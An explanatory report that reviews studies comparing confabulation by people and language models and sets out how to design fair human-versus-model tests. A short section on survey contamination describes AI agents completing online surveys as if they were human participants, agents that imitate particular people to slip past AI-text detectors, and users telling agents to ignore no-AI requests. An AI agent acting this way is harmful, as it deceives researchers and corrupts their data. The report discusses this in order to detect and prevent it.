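For *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people for each of three tasks and collected 100 answers per task from each of nine models. In the first task, respondents read 39 statements about good and bad behavior in two animal communities. The larger community had 18 good reports and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportions were the same. Respondents then chose a teammate from one of the communities. The second task was similar, but respondents chose which of two companies to invest in. In the third, they read two ambiguous stories, one about a surge of emails and a promotion decision, and rated how strongly the events were connected on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain".

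| Result | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Average rating of the connection | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that models see illusory patterns more often than people do. The first two tasks are poor evidence for this. Preferring the larger group is not necessarily a mistake, because a long record of good behavior is less likely to be luck than a short one. The researchers also discarded replies in which the model refused to choose, so they would have excluded a correct answer that the groups did not differ.

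Asking one model the same question 100 times is different from asking 100 people. If 54 people prefer the larger community and 46 the smaller, the group looks almost unbiased, even if each person has a strong preference. A model with only a slight preference may still choose the same community nearly every time.

The third task is more convincing. When Mai and colleagues changed the stories so that the order of events was evidence against a connection, the ratings of the four models they retested fell to about 2.6. Those models could use evidence against a connection, but they treated ambiguous evidence as support for one. Still, a high rating is a poor inference rather than a false memory or an invented fact, and Mai and colleagues distinguish it from hallucination, so a study of confabulation should report it separately.

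### Hospital documents by physicians and models

Some comparisons use real work instead of test questions. When a patient leaves hospital, a physician writes a discharge summary to tell the next doctor what happened. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares 100 such summaries from a hospital in San Francisco with versions that a model wrote from the same patients' notes. Physicians who did not know which version was which found an average of 2.9 errors per summary in the model's versions and 1.8 in the physician-written ones.

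Those totals include omissions, which are not confabulations and account for most of the gap. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, left out important information about twice as often as the physicians. It also made inaccurate statements somewhat more often, but hallucinated about as often as they did. Some of the statements counted as physicians' hallucinations may be true, because a physician who has treated a patient can know things that aren't in the notes, and a reviewer has only the notes to check against.

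Three other hospital studies also used reviewers who did not know who had written each text:

- In New York, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, had junior doctors spend three minutes improving each summary before senior doctors compared the pairs.
- In Groningen, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, asked reviewers whether they would trust each of 292 pairs of summaries, with no editing of the model's text.
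- In Beijing, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, compared 70 pairs of consent forms, which explain the risks and benefits of a treatment to a patient.

| Hospital | Model | Measure | Physicians | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | GPT-4 Turbo | Hallucinations per summary | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| San Francisco | GPT-4 Turbo | Inaccuracies per summary | 0.65 | 0.93 |
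| New York | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Ratings that found this side freer of confabulation | 26% | 9.5% |
| Groningen | GPT-4o | Summaries that both reviewers trusted | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| Beijing | DeepSeek-V4-pro | Forms with a hallucination | 0% | 27% |
| Beijing | DeepSeek-V4-pro | Forms with an omission | 20% | 9% |

The New York and Groningen results favor the physicians, but neither measures the rate of false statements. In New York, most ratings showed no difference, and the junior doctors could have removed or added errors while editing. In Groningen, reviewers gave the physicians and the model similar scores for correctness, so they may have distrusted the model's summaries for other reasons, such as missing information.

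Xie and colleagues found that the model and the physicians differed most clearly in the kind of error they made. The model's hallucinations were mostly plausible guesses about a patient, stated as facts. The physicians never did this, although with only 70 forms their true rate could be as high as about 5%. They more often left out a patient's particular risks, but the difference in omissions could be due to chance. The model's forms also covered more, and reviewers gave their sections on alternative treatments a median score of 5, compared with 1 for the physicians'. A physician who writes almost nothing about alternatives has little chance to say anything false about them, so counting forms with errors favors the physicians.

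Invented reasons can be especially hard to notice. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated patient records, describes a model writing that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse. The doctor had actually increased it because the patient tolerated the lower dose. The increase was real, so a reader who checked only the prescription would have missed the error.

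### Journalists' summaries that add to the article

Journalists would score badly on a test that counts every unsupported statement as a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compared journalists' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with those of four early models. Three trained readers checked each summary against the article, and the table counts only words that all three marked as unsupported.

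| Summaries with at least one problem | Journalists | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Any unsupported content | 77% | 73–79% |
| Information that the article does not contain | 73% | 63–72% |
| Information from the article, misrepresented | 7% | 17–20% |

The journalists' high rate comes from how the dataset was built. Each "summary" is an article's opening sentence, and the rest of the article is the source. If a journalist mentions the year of an election in the first sentence and never repeats it, the year counts as unsupported. The models' additions were often false, as when one model called the politician Zac Goldsmith "Zac Goldwin".

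When readers checked the models' unsupported summaries against outside sources, they found few that were true. Even for the best model, only 35% of all summaries were either supported by the article or factually correct. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' summaries were true and did not check them against outside sources. They were probably right in most cases, but without that check the study has no human rate of false statements. The fairest comparison it offers is the rate of misrepresented information, where the journalists made less than half as many errors as any of the four models, all of which are now badly out of date.

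### Misquoted papers and invented ones

Scientists often make claims that the papers they cite do not support. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 claims in medical publications against their cited sources. They estimate that 17% of the claims were wrong in some way and 8% seriously misrepresented the source. In one minor error, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The publications date from 1984 to 2022, so nearly all appeared before ChatGPT, and the error rate did not improve over that time.

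The same researchers' earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), put the error rate at 25%. The difference comes mostly from the denominator. Authors often cite one reference for several claims, and many of the older studies divided the number of wrong claims by the number of references. When Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of claims in those studies and recalculated, the 2015 result fell to 17%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* had already made a similar correction and found a rate of 14.5%.

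For a confabulation baseline, the 8% figure is more useful than the 17% figure, which includes citations of a review instead of the original study, even when the claim is true. Neither figure measures errors of memory, because scientists can look at their sources while they write.

Models also cite papers that do not exist. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, earlier studies estimated that 30–69% of the references models generate on biomedical topics are fabricated. Such references are much rarer in published papers, where an audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023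 to one in 277 in early 2026.

The 2023 figure suggests that scientists rarely invented references before they began writing with AI. The later increase probably comes from authors who pasted in a model's references without checking them, though dishonest authors and companies that sell fake papers also invent references. The scale is uncertain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also examined preprints, estimates about 147,000 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone.

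People mostly misdescribe real papers, while models also make papers up. But the conditions were unequal. Scientists copy references from databases, and hardly anyone asks them to produce a full citation from memory. When Claude Opus 4.5 could search the web, it gave far fewer faulty references on HalluHard. To find out how much of the difference between people and models comes from these conditions, researchers would have to ask scientists for references without letting them look anything up, and see whether they invented papers or left the answer blank.

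### A Slovenian attempt at a shared test

Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, propose a test of confabulation for both people and models. It would build on the DRM word-list task but test long-term memory, using ambiguous or misleading cues that people have to check against what they know. The researchers plan to measure people's accuracy, reaction times and mental effort, and to give models parallel tasks. They expect models to confabulate more when a prompt is vague.

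The main flaw in giving models a word list is that the list stays in their context, and testing long-term memory would avoid this. But Šardi and Repovš also plan to use "tailored prompts" for the models. If these contained hints or warnings that the people did not get, the results would not be comparable. The publication is a plan and has no results yet.

A second publication, *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models* by Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, comes from a Slovenian research project on confabulation in generative AI and human cognition. Three cognitive science students labeled 608 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and judged 359 of them (59%) to be confabulatory. Common types included accepting a false premise and covering up a gap in knowledge, especially when the model saw the prompt without any earlier conversation.

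The researchers designed the prompts to make the model confabulate, so the 59% does not estimate how often it does so in ordinary use. The responses also averaged 564 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and longer responses have more chances to include a false statement. The "human" in the title refers to the students who labeled the responses. No people answered the prompts, so the study has no human rate to compare with the model's.

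## Designing a test that people and models can both take fairly

### Choosing the people to compare with

The claim that models make things up less than people do is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify the people, questions or tools it covers. A testable version would be "This model gives fewer wrong answers per 100 general-knowledge questions than American adults do when both answer from memory and may decline to answer." Researchers should write down such a claim before collecting data, because it determines whom they need to recruit.

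A claim about people in general, like Amodei's, should be tested against average adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the share of them that an AI system outperforms. That share is more informative than an average, since a model could beat the average person and still do worse than a third of the sample. But average adults don't do most of the jobs a model might take over, so a model that knows more tax law than a typical adult may still be a bad tax adviser.

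Experts are a suitable baseline for claims about professional advice, but they are expensive and hard to recruit, and the ones who take part may not be typical. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), for example, surveyed lawyers recruited through school alumni contacts. Experts also seldom work from memory alone, so a closed-book test may make their advice look less accurate than it is.

An employer considering replacing workers with a model should compare it with those workers when they have their usual tools. The hospital studies of discharge summaries came close to this. But the tools change what the test measures. Burnell and colleagues point out that if an AI system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of how well it searches, and the same is true of people. The test should therefore be closed-book if the claim is about memory and allow the job's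 usual tools if the claim is about job performance.

For chatbots that people use as reference works, the error rate of a good encyclopedia is a better standard than that of any group of people. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of a treaty might otherwise have looked it up, and nobody would buy an encyclopedia just because it had fewer errors than an average adult would make. But the encyclopedia standard doesn't help to test a claim that compares models with people, or to judge work such as writing a discharge summary, for which no reference work exists.

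If the researcher has chosen the wrong group, people's accuracy will often be close to zero or close to 100%. When adults know almost none of the answers, as with Coane and Umanath's hardest questions, their error rate mostly reflects how willing they are to guess. The result for graduates may also be the reverse of the result for everyone else, in which case the researcher should report the two groups separately and drop the claim about people in general.

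### Giving both sides the same chance to know

A fair test of confabulation also has to account for how much more a model has read than any person. Researchers can do this by having people and models study new material, by matching the questions, or by testing experts in their own field.

The test could use new material, such as a history of an invented town. People might read it for half an hour and take the test the next day without it. A model can still read whatever is in its prompt, so the researcher would have to train it further on the text and then test it without the text. Neither the people nor the model would have seen the facts before, so the researcher would know exactly what each had the chance to learn. But one reading by a person has no obvious equivalent in training, outsiders often can't train the strongest models, and the extra training may change how readily a model answers.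 To check the questions, the researcher can give them to people who haven't read the text and to the model before its extra training. If either the people or the model get more than a few right, the questions contain clues or overlap with general knowledge.

Matching works with questions about the real world and needs no extra training. In a pilot, separate participants and the model answer a large pool of questions, and the researcher keeps those that both get right equally often. The pilot has to use forced report, in which respondents answer every question and guess where necessary, because accuracy under free report also depends on which questions they choose to answer. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), one model got 22% of a set of AA-Omniscience questions right when it had to answer all of them, but 45% of those it chose to answer. The lower figure is closer to the model's actual knowledge.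 Matching people and models on the higher one would remove part of the difference the test is meant to measure.

Suppose people get 30% of the pool right and the model gets 75%, and the researcher keeps the questions that each side got right about half the time in a pilot. These questions are easier than average for people and harder than average for the model. Some will have been kept only because of chance results in the pilot, so in the main test people will tend to score below 50% and the model above it. A larger pilot reduces this drift. After the scored test, the researcher can measure it by asking both sides to guess the answers to the questions they skipped. If people have then got 44% of all the questions right and the model 58%, the matching has failed.

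Matching equalizes how much people and models know, but the gaps in their knowledge can still have different causes. Questions that a well-read model gets wrong may be unusually misleading, for example because many websites repeat the same mistake. The researcher also has to repeat the matching for every new model.

Testing experts in their own field relies on a looser idea of fairness. A nurse has good reason to learn drug doses, and a model has trained on a lot of text about them, but nobody can say whether they had equal chances to learn. The nurse may know about a recent change in practice that hasn't been written up, while the model may have trained on a thousand times as many articles as the nurse has read. Swapping the questions between professions is a useful check. If nurses do no better than accountants on the nursing questions, those questions don't test expertise. The swap also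 shows whether experts decline to answer more often outside their own field, and researchers can compare the model's results in the same two fields with the experts' results.

Matched questions are the most practical of the three designs for a claim about people in general. Testing experts in their own field is better for a claim about a profession. New material is worth the extra work for studying memory itself.

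### Mixing four kinds of question

A test needs questions that deserve an answer and questions that don't, or respondents could do well just by answering everything or declining everything.

| Kind of question | Example | Good reply | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | What is the capital of Iraq? | Baghdad | Another city, stated as fact |
| Invented item | What is a pericline circuit? | I've never heard of it | Any explanation |
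| False premise | When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Literature? | She never did | Any year |
| Not covered by the studied material | How old was the mayor? (The text gives no age.) | The text doesn't say | Any age |

The last kind of question works only if the people and the models have studied the same text. It resembles an interviewer's question about a detail that the witness never saw.

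The researcher should report separate error rates for answerable questions and questions about invented items, because a combined rate depends on the mix. If someone answers 20% of the answerable questions wrongly and gives an explanation for 40% of the invented items, the combined rate is 24% when a fifth of the questions are about invented items and 30% when half are.

People can also work out the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions during the test. Someone who has spotted three invented terms will be suspicious of the fourth, whereas a model that gets each question in a new conversation has no earlier questions to learn from. To limit this, the researcher can make most questions answerable, shuffle all the questions, and warn both people and models that some may contain mistakes. If people still decline more answerable questions in the second half than in the first, they have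 probably become suspicious, though they may also be tired. In that case, their first few answers are the fairest comparison with the model's.

Several kinds of ready-made questions exist. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses 1,374 questions with false premises and 1,287 questions about research papers, some of which the paper does not answer. One version of its instructions lets the model reply "I don't know" or "False premise". The second option makes the test easier by revealing that some premises are false, so people would need to see it too. Published questions may also be in a model's training text, so Burnell and colleagues recommend using private ones. They also recommend an independent check of both the questions and the results.

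Invented items are easier to replace than published questions, because the program Jung and Gonen wrote can produce new ones for any subject. They asked two fluent English speakers to rate how realistic and how specific the items were. Invented technical terms were rated as highly as rare real ones. Invented names of events and works were equally realistic but less specific, so a careful reader might spot some of them because they are vague. A researcher should collect such ratings and search for each item on the web just before the test. If many people independently give the same explanation of an "invented" item, it may exist or closely resemble something that does.

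### Checking the wording before the test

A preregistered study of unclear questions shows how easily faulty wording gets into a test. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and an incomplete one that left out whom or what it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 34% of the incomplete questions. Of the answers they gave, 39% were wrong on the clear versions and 52% on the incomplete ones.

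Errors per question asked instead fell slightly when the information was missing, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models answered fewer questions. An accidental gap in the wording can therefore raise one error rate and lower another.

Sadi and colleagues later found that 14 of their "clear" questions were faulty too. They came from a multiple-choice test and began with phrases such as "Which of the following", but the options were missing. The models got 92% of their answers to these questions wrong. Removing the faulty questions lowered the error rate for clear questions from 39% to 34%. Those five points would have looked like hallucination even if every other part of the study had been perfect.

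The models declined or asked for clarification on a clear question only 12 times, and nine of those cases involved the 14 faulty questions. Anyone running a pilot should therefore read every question that respondents decline unusually often, especially if they ask what it means.

The two people who scored the answers also mistakenly counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the scoring rules classed them as abstentions, and the researchers had to change 247 labels. The scorers had agreed on 92.5% of the answers that both checked for correctness, because they had made the same mistake. A chatbot can respond to an unclear question with one of its own, but someone filling in a form usually can't. People and models should therefore both have the option of replying "The question is unclear".

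Sadi and colleagues tested only models, so the study doesn't show how people would handle the incomplete questions. A pilot with people is the best way to find out, and it can also reveal errors in the answer key. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that people often disagreed with the official answers to common AI benchmarks. If the participants who do best on the rest of the test give the same "wrong" answer to one question, the key may be wrong.

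### Giving the same instructions and answer format

The conditions of a human test can affect how people compare with models. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people and 20 models on the same questions about pictures. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, 13 of the models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, only six did. On questions that originally had more than two options, people's accuracy was also 16 to 21 points lower with all the options than with just two.

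Few benchmark designers report the conditions under which they tested people. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports on benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline. Only one report stated a time limit for human participants.

Unequal access to the material can leave a pattern in the errors. In Kang and colleagues' study, three of the ten benchmarks supplied 30% of the questions but 76% of those that strong models got right and most people got wrong. Some of the pictures in these questions contained small details that people may have been unable to see on a screen of fixed size. The same could happen in a text-based test if people had to read a long document on a phone. When one side's errors cluster like this, the researcher should check whether that side could see everything it needed.

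People and models should also get the same examples, including both answers and abstentions. The researcher should then count the replies that don't fit the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may fail a test only because it can't answer in the required form. Many unreadable replies from one side suggest a problem with the format, which the researcher should fix instead of counting those replies as errors.

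### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

Both sides need to know what a wrong answer costs. The arithmetic behind the penalties in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also gives the right confidence threshold for any penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points, an answer with a probability p of being right earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

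points. This is more than zero only if

p > k/(1 + k).

A respondent who wants as many points as possible should therefore answer only when their confidence is above k/(1 + k). The table shows this threshold for four penalties, along with the average score for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty k | Answer only if more than | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
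| 0 | 0% sure | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% sure | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −3.0 |

Someone who is 60% sure should therefore answer when the penalty is 1 and decline when it is 3.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent rule that rewards abstention instead of penalizing errors. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and an abstention earns k/(1 + k) points. With k = 3, an abstention earns 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from every score and multiplying by 4 gives 1, −3 and 0 again, so the best strategy is the same. People may still react differently to a loss than to a missed gain, so people and models should read the same version.

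Stating the scoring rule can change the result a lot. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a factual quiz, and scored the answers with a penalty of 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt didn't mention the scoring and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22. A researcher who told only the people about the penalty would therefore put the model at a disadvantage.

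At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even though they had been told the rule, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a respondent scores below zero whenever more than a quarter of their answers are wrong. This can happen because the respondent is overconfident or ignores the rule. Asking for a confidence rating with each answer helps distinguish the two. A respondent who is often wrong when "90% sure" is overconfident, while one who answers despite being only "40% sure" isn't following the rule.

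A model can also abstain often without responding to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models, using the rule that rewards abstention. At a threshold of 75%, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, they barely took the threshold into account. The four larger models in Kalai and colleagues' study did abstain more as the threshold rose, so ignoring it may be mostly a weakness of small models.

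To check for this problem, the researcher should run the test with at least two penalties, such as 1 and 3. Coverage, the share of questions answered, should fall as the penalty rises. If it doesn't, the result reflects the respondent's habits or the wording of the prompt. With a model, the researcher can also compare individual questions, because a model that declines a question at the lower penalty should also decline it at the higher one. Moon found that, without the line about abstaining, one version broke this rule on 40% of the questions. People remember questions they have already seen, so each penalty needs its own group of people.

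Points matter more to people if they are worth money, but the payment must follow the same rule as the score. Koriat and Goldsmith's students had little to lose by guessing once they were far behind. To avoid this, the researcher can start everyone with enough to cover the worst case. If a 100-question test deducts 3 points for each wrong answer and pays 2 cents per point, the largest possible loss is 300 points, or $6, so a participant who starts with a $6 bonus always has something to lose. *Generative Gap Filling* instead raffled two $100 gift cards among participants who answered correctly. In a test of confabulation, a raffle like this would encourage guessing, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than an abstention. A prize for the highest score would cause a similar problem, since someone in second place has a reason to take risks.

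### Recruiting and supervising people

Where researchers recruit can matter more than how they screen people afterwards. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compares 5,200 respondents from ten online platforms. Companies that run their own panels supplied better data than marketplaces that pass on respondents from many sources. The panels cost more per respondent, but were cheaper per respondent who met the quality standards. This result needs some caution because Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study was funded by Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants.

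A panel that supplies careful respondents may still not represent adults in general, because the people who join may be better educated or more used to quizzes. The researcher can set quotas for age, education and region, and compare the final sample with census figures. If the two differ greatly, the researcher has to narrow the claim, for example to regular survey takers.

Pay should be high enough that people don't have to rush. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $15 an hour, and *Generative Gap Filling* paid about $12. A short time limit causes hasty mistakes, while a long one leaves time to look things up. In Coane and Umanath's quiz, people took about 18 seconds on average to answer, so 40 seconds would be enough for most questions, though a fast typist could still manage a search. If the limit is too short, many answers will arrive in the last few seconds. If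 people are looking things up, they will be unusually accurate on obscure questions and take longer to answer them.

A few very easy questions help identify people who aren't paying attention. Kang and colleagues included eight such checks in their online study and kept only people who failed at most two. Researchers should set a rule like this before the test begins and base it on questions separate from the scored ones, so that it doesn't exclude people just for knowing little. They can then report the error rate with and without the excluded people to show how much the result depends on the rule.

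The surest way to keep a test closed-book is to supervise people, either in a room without their phones or by video. Millière and Rathkopf mention two students whose marks are misleading, one who cheats and one who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. Supervision prevents cheating but may worsen anxiety. If supervising everyone is too expensive, the researcher can supervise a randomly chosen part of the sample. If unsupervised people get 41% right and supervised people get 33%, the most likely reason is that some unsupervised people looked up answers, and the supervised result is the better baseline.

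The researcher should also turn off the model's web search and other tools, record its exact version and settings, and check the logs for searches. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, calls for corresponding details about the people tested, including their number and qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, how much time they had, and any differences between their test and the model's.

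### When participants use AI

If a participant copies answers from a chatbot, the test compares two models instead of a person and a model. Recent estimates of how often this happens vary widely.

Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected people of using AI if they copied survey text and pasted in a long answer, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* uses a similar method, comparing the keys people pressed with the length of their answers. The study of ten platforms instead looked for AI agents, programs that fill in a whole survey by themselves.

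| Study | Platform | What the researchers looked for | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific (50 people) | Help from AI | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk (49 people) | Help from AI | 84% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | Prolific (928 people) | Help from AI or another person | about 9% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence* | Mechanical Turk | AI agents | 11–16% |
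| *AI Agent Prevalence* | Nine other platforms | AI agents | 1% or less |

The two figures for Prolific agree well, although 8% of 50 is only four people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, is unsuitable for a human baseline. People on the other platforms may still use AI, because the low figures for agents don't include people who ask a chatbot for an answer. The same study found signs that people used AI to help with their answers, especially on difficult questions, which a confabulation test needs.

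Participants' use of chatbots can change a baseline slightly or overwhelm it. Suppose unaided people get 37 of every 100 questions right and 23 wrong, as in Wertgen and Richter's quiz, while people who use a chatbot get 90 right and 8 wrong. If 9% of participants use one, the measured rates are 42 right and 22 wrong. If 84% do, the rates are 82 right and 10 wrong, and most of the errors counted as human come from the chatbot. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, people who apparently had help scored up to 1.5 standard deviations above the others, which in a normal distribution would be better than about 93% of them.

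Several familiar checks no longer work well:

- Speed: the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six.
- Ordinary attention checks: according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, AI agents now pass nearly all the conventional ones.
- Puzzles based on psychology: *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that current models can already solve a set that other researchers had proposed for catching bots.
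- Programs that recognize AI-written text: Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that these catch simple uses of AI. They do little better than chance against agents that imitate a particular person.
- Blocking copy and paste: when Xu and Malkin tried this on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

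Records of what people do on the page are more informative. Copy-and-paste records and participants' own admissions together identified every response that Xu and Malkin suspected after reading the data by hand. But they had no independent proof of who had used AI, so the method's true accuracy is unknown. Switching browser tabs was a weaker sign, with many false alarms and misses.

These methods work better on surveys with long answers than on quizzes. Someone who looks up the capital of Iraq can type "Baghdad" by hand, which leaves no pasted text and a keystroke count that matches the answer. A quiz could include a few questions that need a sentence or two, such as "How do you know this?", so that the methods can be used on those answers. Xu and Malkin's open-ended attention checks are another option. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical",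 while most other people wrote "round" or "circle".

Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* describes a further check, the "reverse shibboleth", a question that a language model can answer easily but most people can't. A participant who correctly answers several of these on unrelated subjects has probably had help. The questions shouldn't count toward the score. One right answer isn't enough to exclude anyone, because that rule would remove the most knowledgeable people and make the human baseline too weak.

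Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, though this could be chance. The request also affected AI agents. In February 2026 tests, Claude's browser agent refused to complete the survey containing the request in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity's completed it in only 7 of 30. Agents have improved since then, and a user could tell one to ignore the request.

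Other checks test whether a person is at the screen. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a study in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of attempts by AI agents. Prolific's researchers told Retraction Watch that the company's own detection tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. But the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that nobody outside the company can verify such results, because Prolific hasn't made the tool available to other researchers. Neither check would catch a person who passes it and then asks a chatbot for the answers.

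Wrong answers can also reveal chatbot use. Models sometimes make odd mistakes that few people would make independently. If several unsupervised participants give the same unusual wrong answer as a popular chatbot, and no supervised participants do, the unsupervised group has probably been using it.

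## Scoring the answers and analysing the difference

### Splitting answers into claims

People and models write different answers to the same question. Asked who painted *Guernica*, a person may type "Picasso", while a model may add when, where and why he painted it. If the scorer fails every answer that contains anything false, the model has more chances to fail. The scorer should mark the requested fact first and then count the false claims in the rest of the answer. A claim is the smallest statement that could be false by itself, such as when or where Picasso made the painting.

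| Reply | Requested fact | Other claims | False among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Picasso" | Right | 0 | 0 |
| "Pablo Picasso painted it in Madrid in 1937" | Right | 2 | 1 (he painted it in Paris) |
| "Salvador Dalí" | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know, but it hangs in the Louvre" | Abstention | 1 | 1 (it hangs in Madrid) |

The last row matters because models often keep writing after they decline, and 17% of the abstentions that Jung and Gonen read contained false or invented claims. In the earlier example of 100 questions, people average 40 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 45 abstentions, while the model has 80, 12 and 8. If 17% of the model's abstentions contain a false claim, that adds one or two false replies to its 12. People who decline by clicking a button can't add anything false, so people and the model should decline in the same way, preferably in writing.

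### Telling false claims from unsupported ones

An answer key usually contains only the requested fact. A scorer who treats everything else in the answer as a hallucination will penalize true details, and models supply many more such details than people do.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They collected 900 answers from three small open models, and a human annotator marked an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the answer key or included a specific false claim. By this standard, "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination even if the question only asked for the capital of France. Saying "I am not sure" or adding a true detail that isn't in the key doesn't count as a hallucination.

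They then had seven language models judge the same answers. When the prompt defined a hallucination as anything the key did not support, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted. It flagged 76 when the prompt asked for false or contradicted claims instead. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the annotator fairly well under both prompts. Researchers therefore can't assume that two strong models will apply a vague instruction the same way.

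Even with the better prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable answers and missed 12% of the hallucinations. Errors this large can hide a real difference if they fall mostly on one side. In the running example, 27% of the people's answers and 13% of the model's are wrong. Suppose the judge misses 12% of the wrong answers on both sides, but wrongly flags 15% of the model's long correct answers and only 5% of the people's short ones. The measured rates are then 28% for the people and 25% for the model, which reduces the gap from 14 points to three.

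A researcher who uses an automated judge should have people check a random sample of its decisions, with separate results for the human answers and the model's. The judge should also come from a different developer than the model under test, since *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites evidence that automated graders score models from their own family more favorably.

### Hiding the source and using two scorers

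Human scorers can be biased too if they know who wrote an answer. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logic of comments with different authorship labels. Those told that a person had written the comments, alone or with AI, spent about three minutes less on the task than the others and were more easily misled by faulty arguments. Scorers who can see who wrote each quiz answer may be similarly lenient toward the human answers.

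Even with the names removed, a typing mistake suggests that a person wrote the answer, and a neat bulleted list suggests that a model did. An assistant can correct the spelling, strip the formatting and shuffle the answers before the scorers see them. At the end, the scorers should guess the source of each answer. If the two sources are equally common and the scorers guess right much more than half the time, they can still tell the sources apart, and the researcher should at least check whether their scoring mistakes favor the people or the model.

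Two people should score the answers independently, because their disagreements show how much the result depends on judgment. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, a second annotator labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

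Two people who each call a little under half of the answers hallucinations would agree on about half of them by chance. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore about (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80, or 0.81 with the exact figures.

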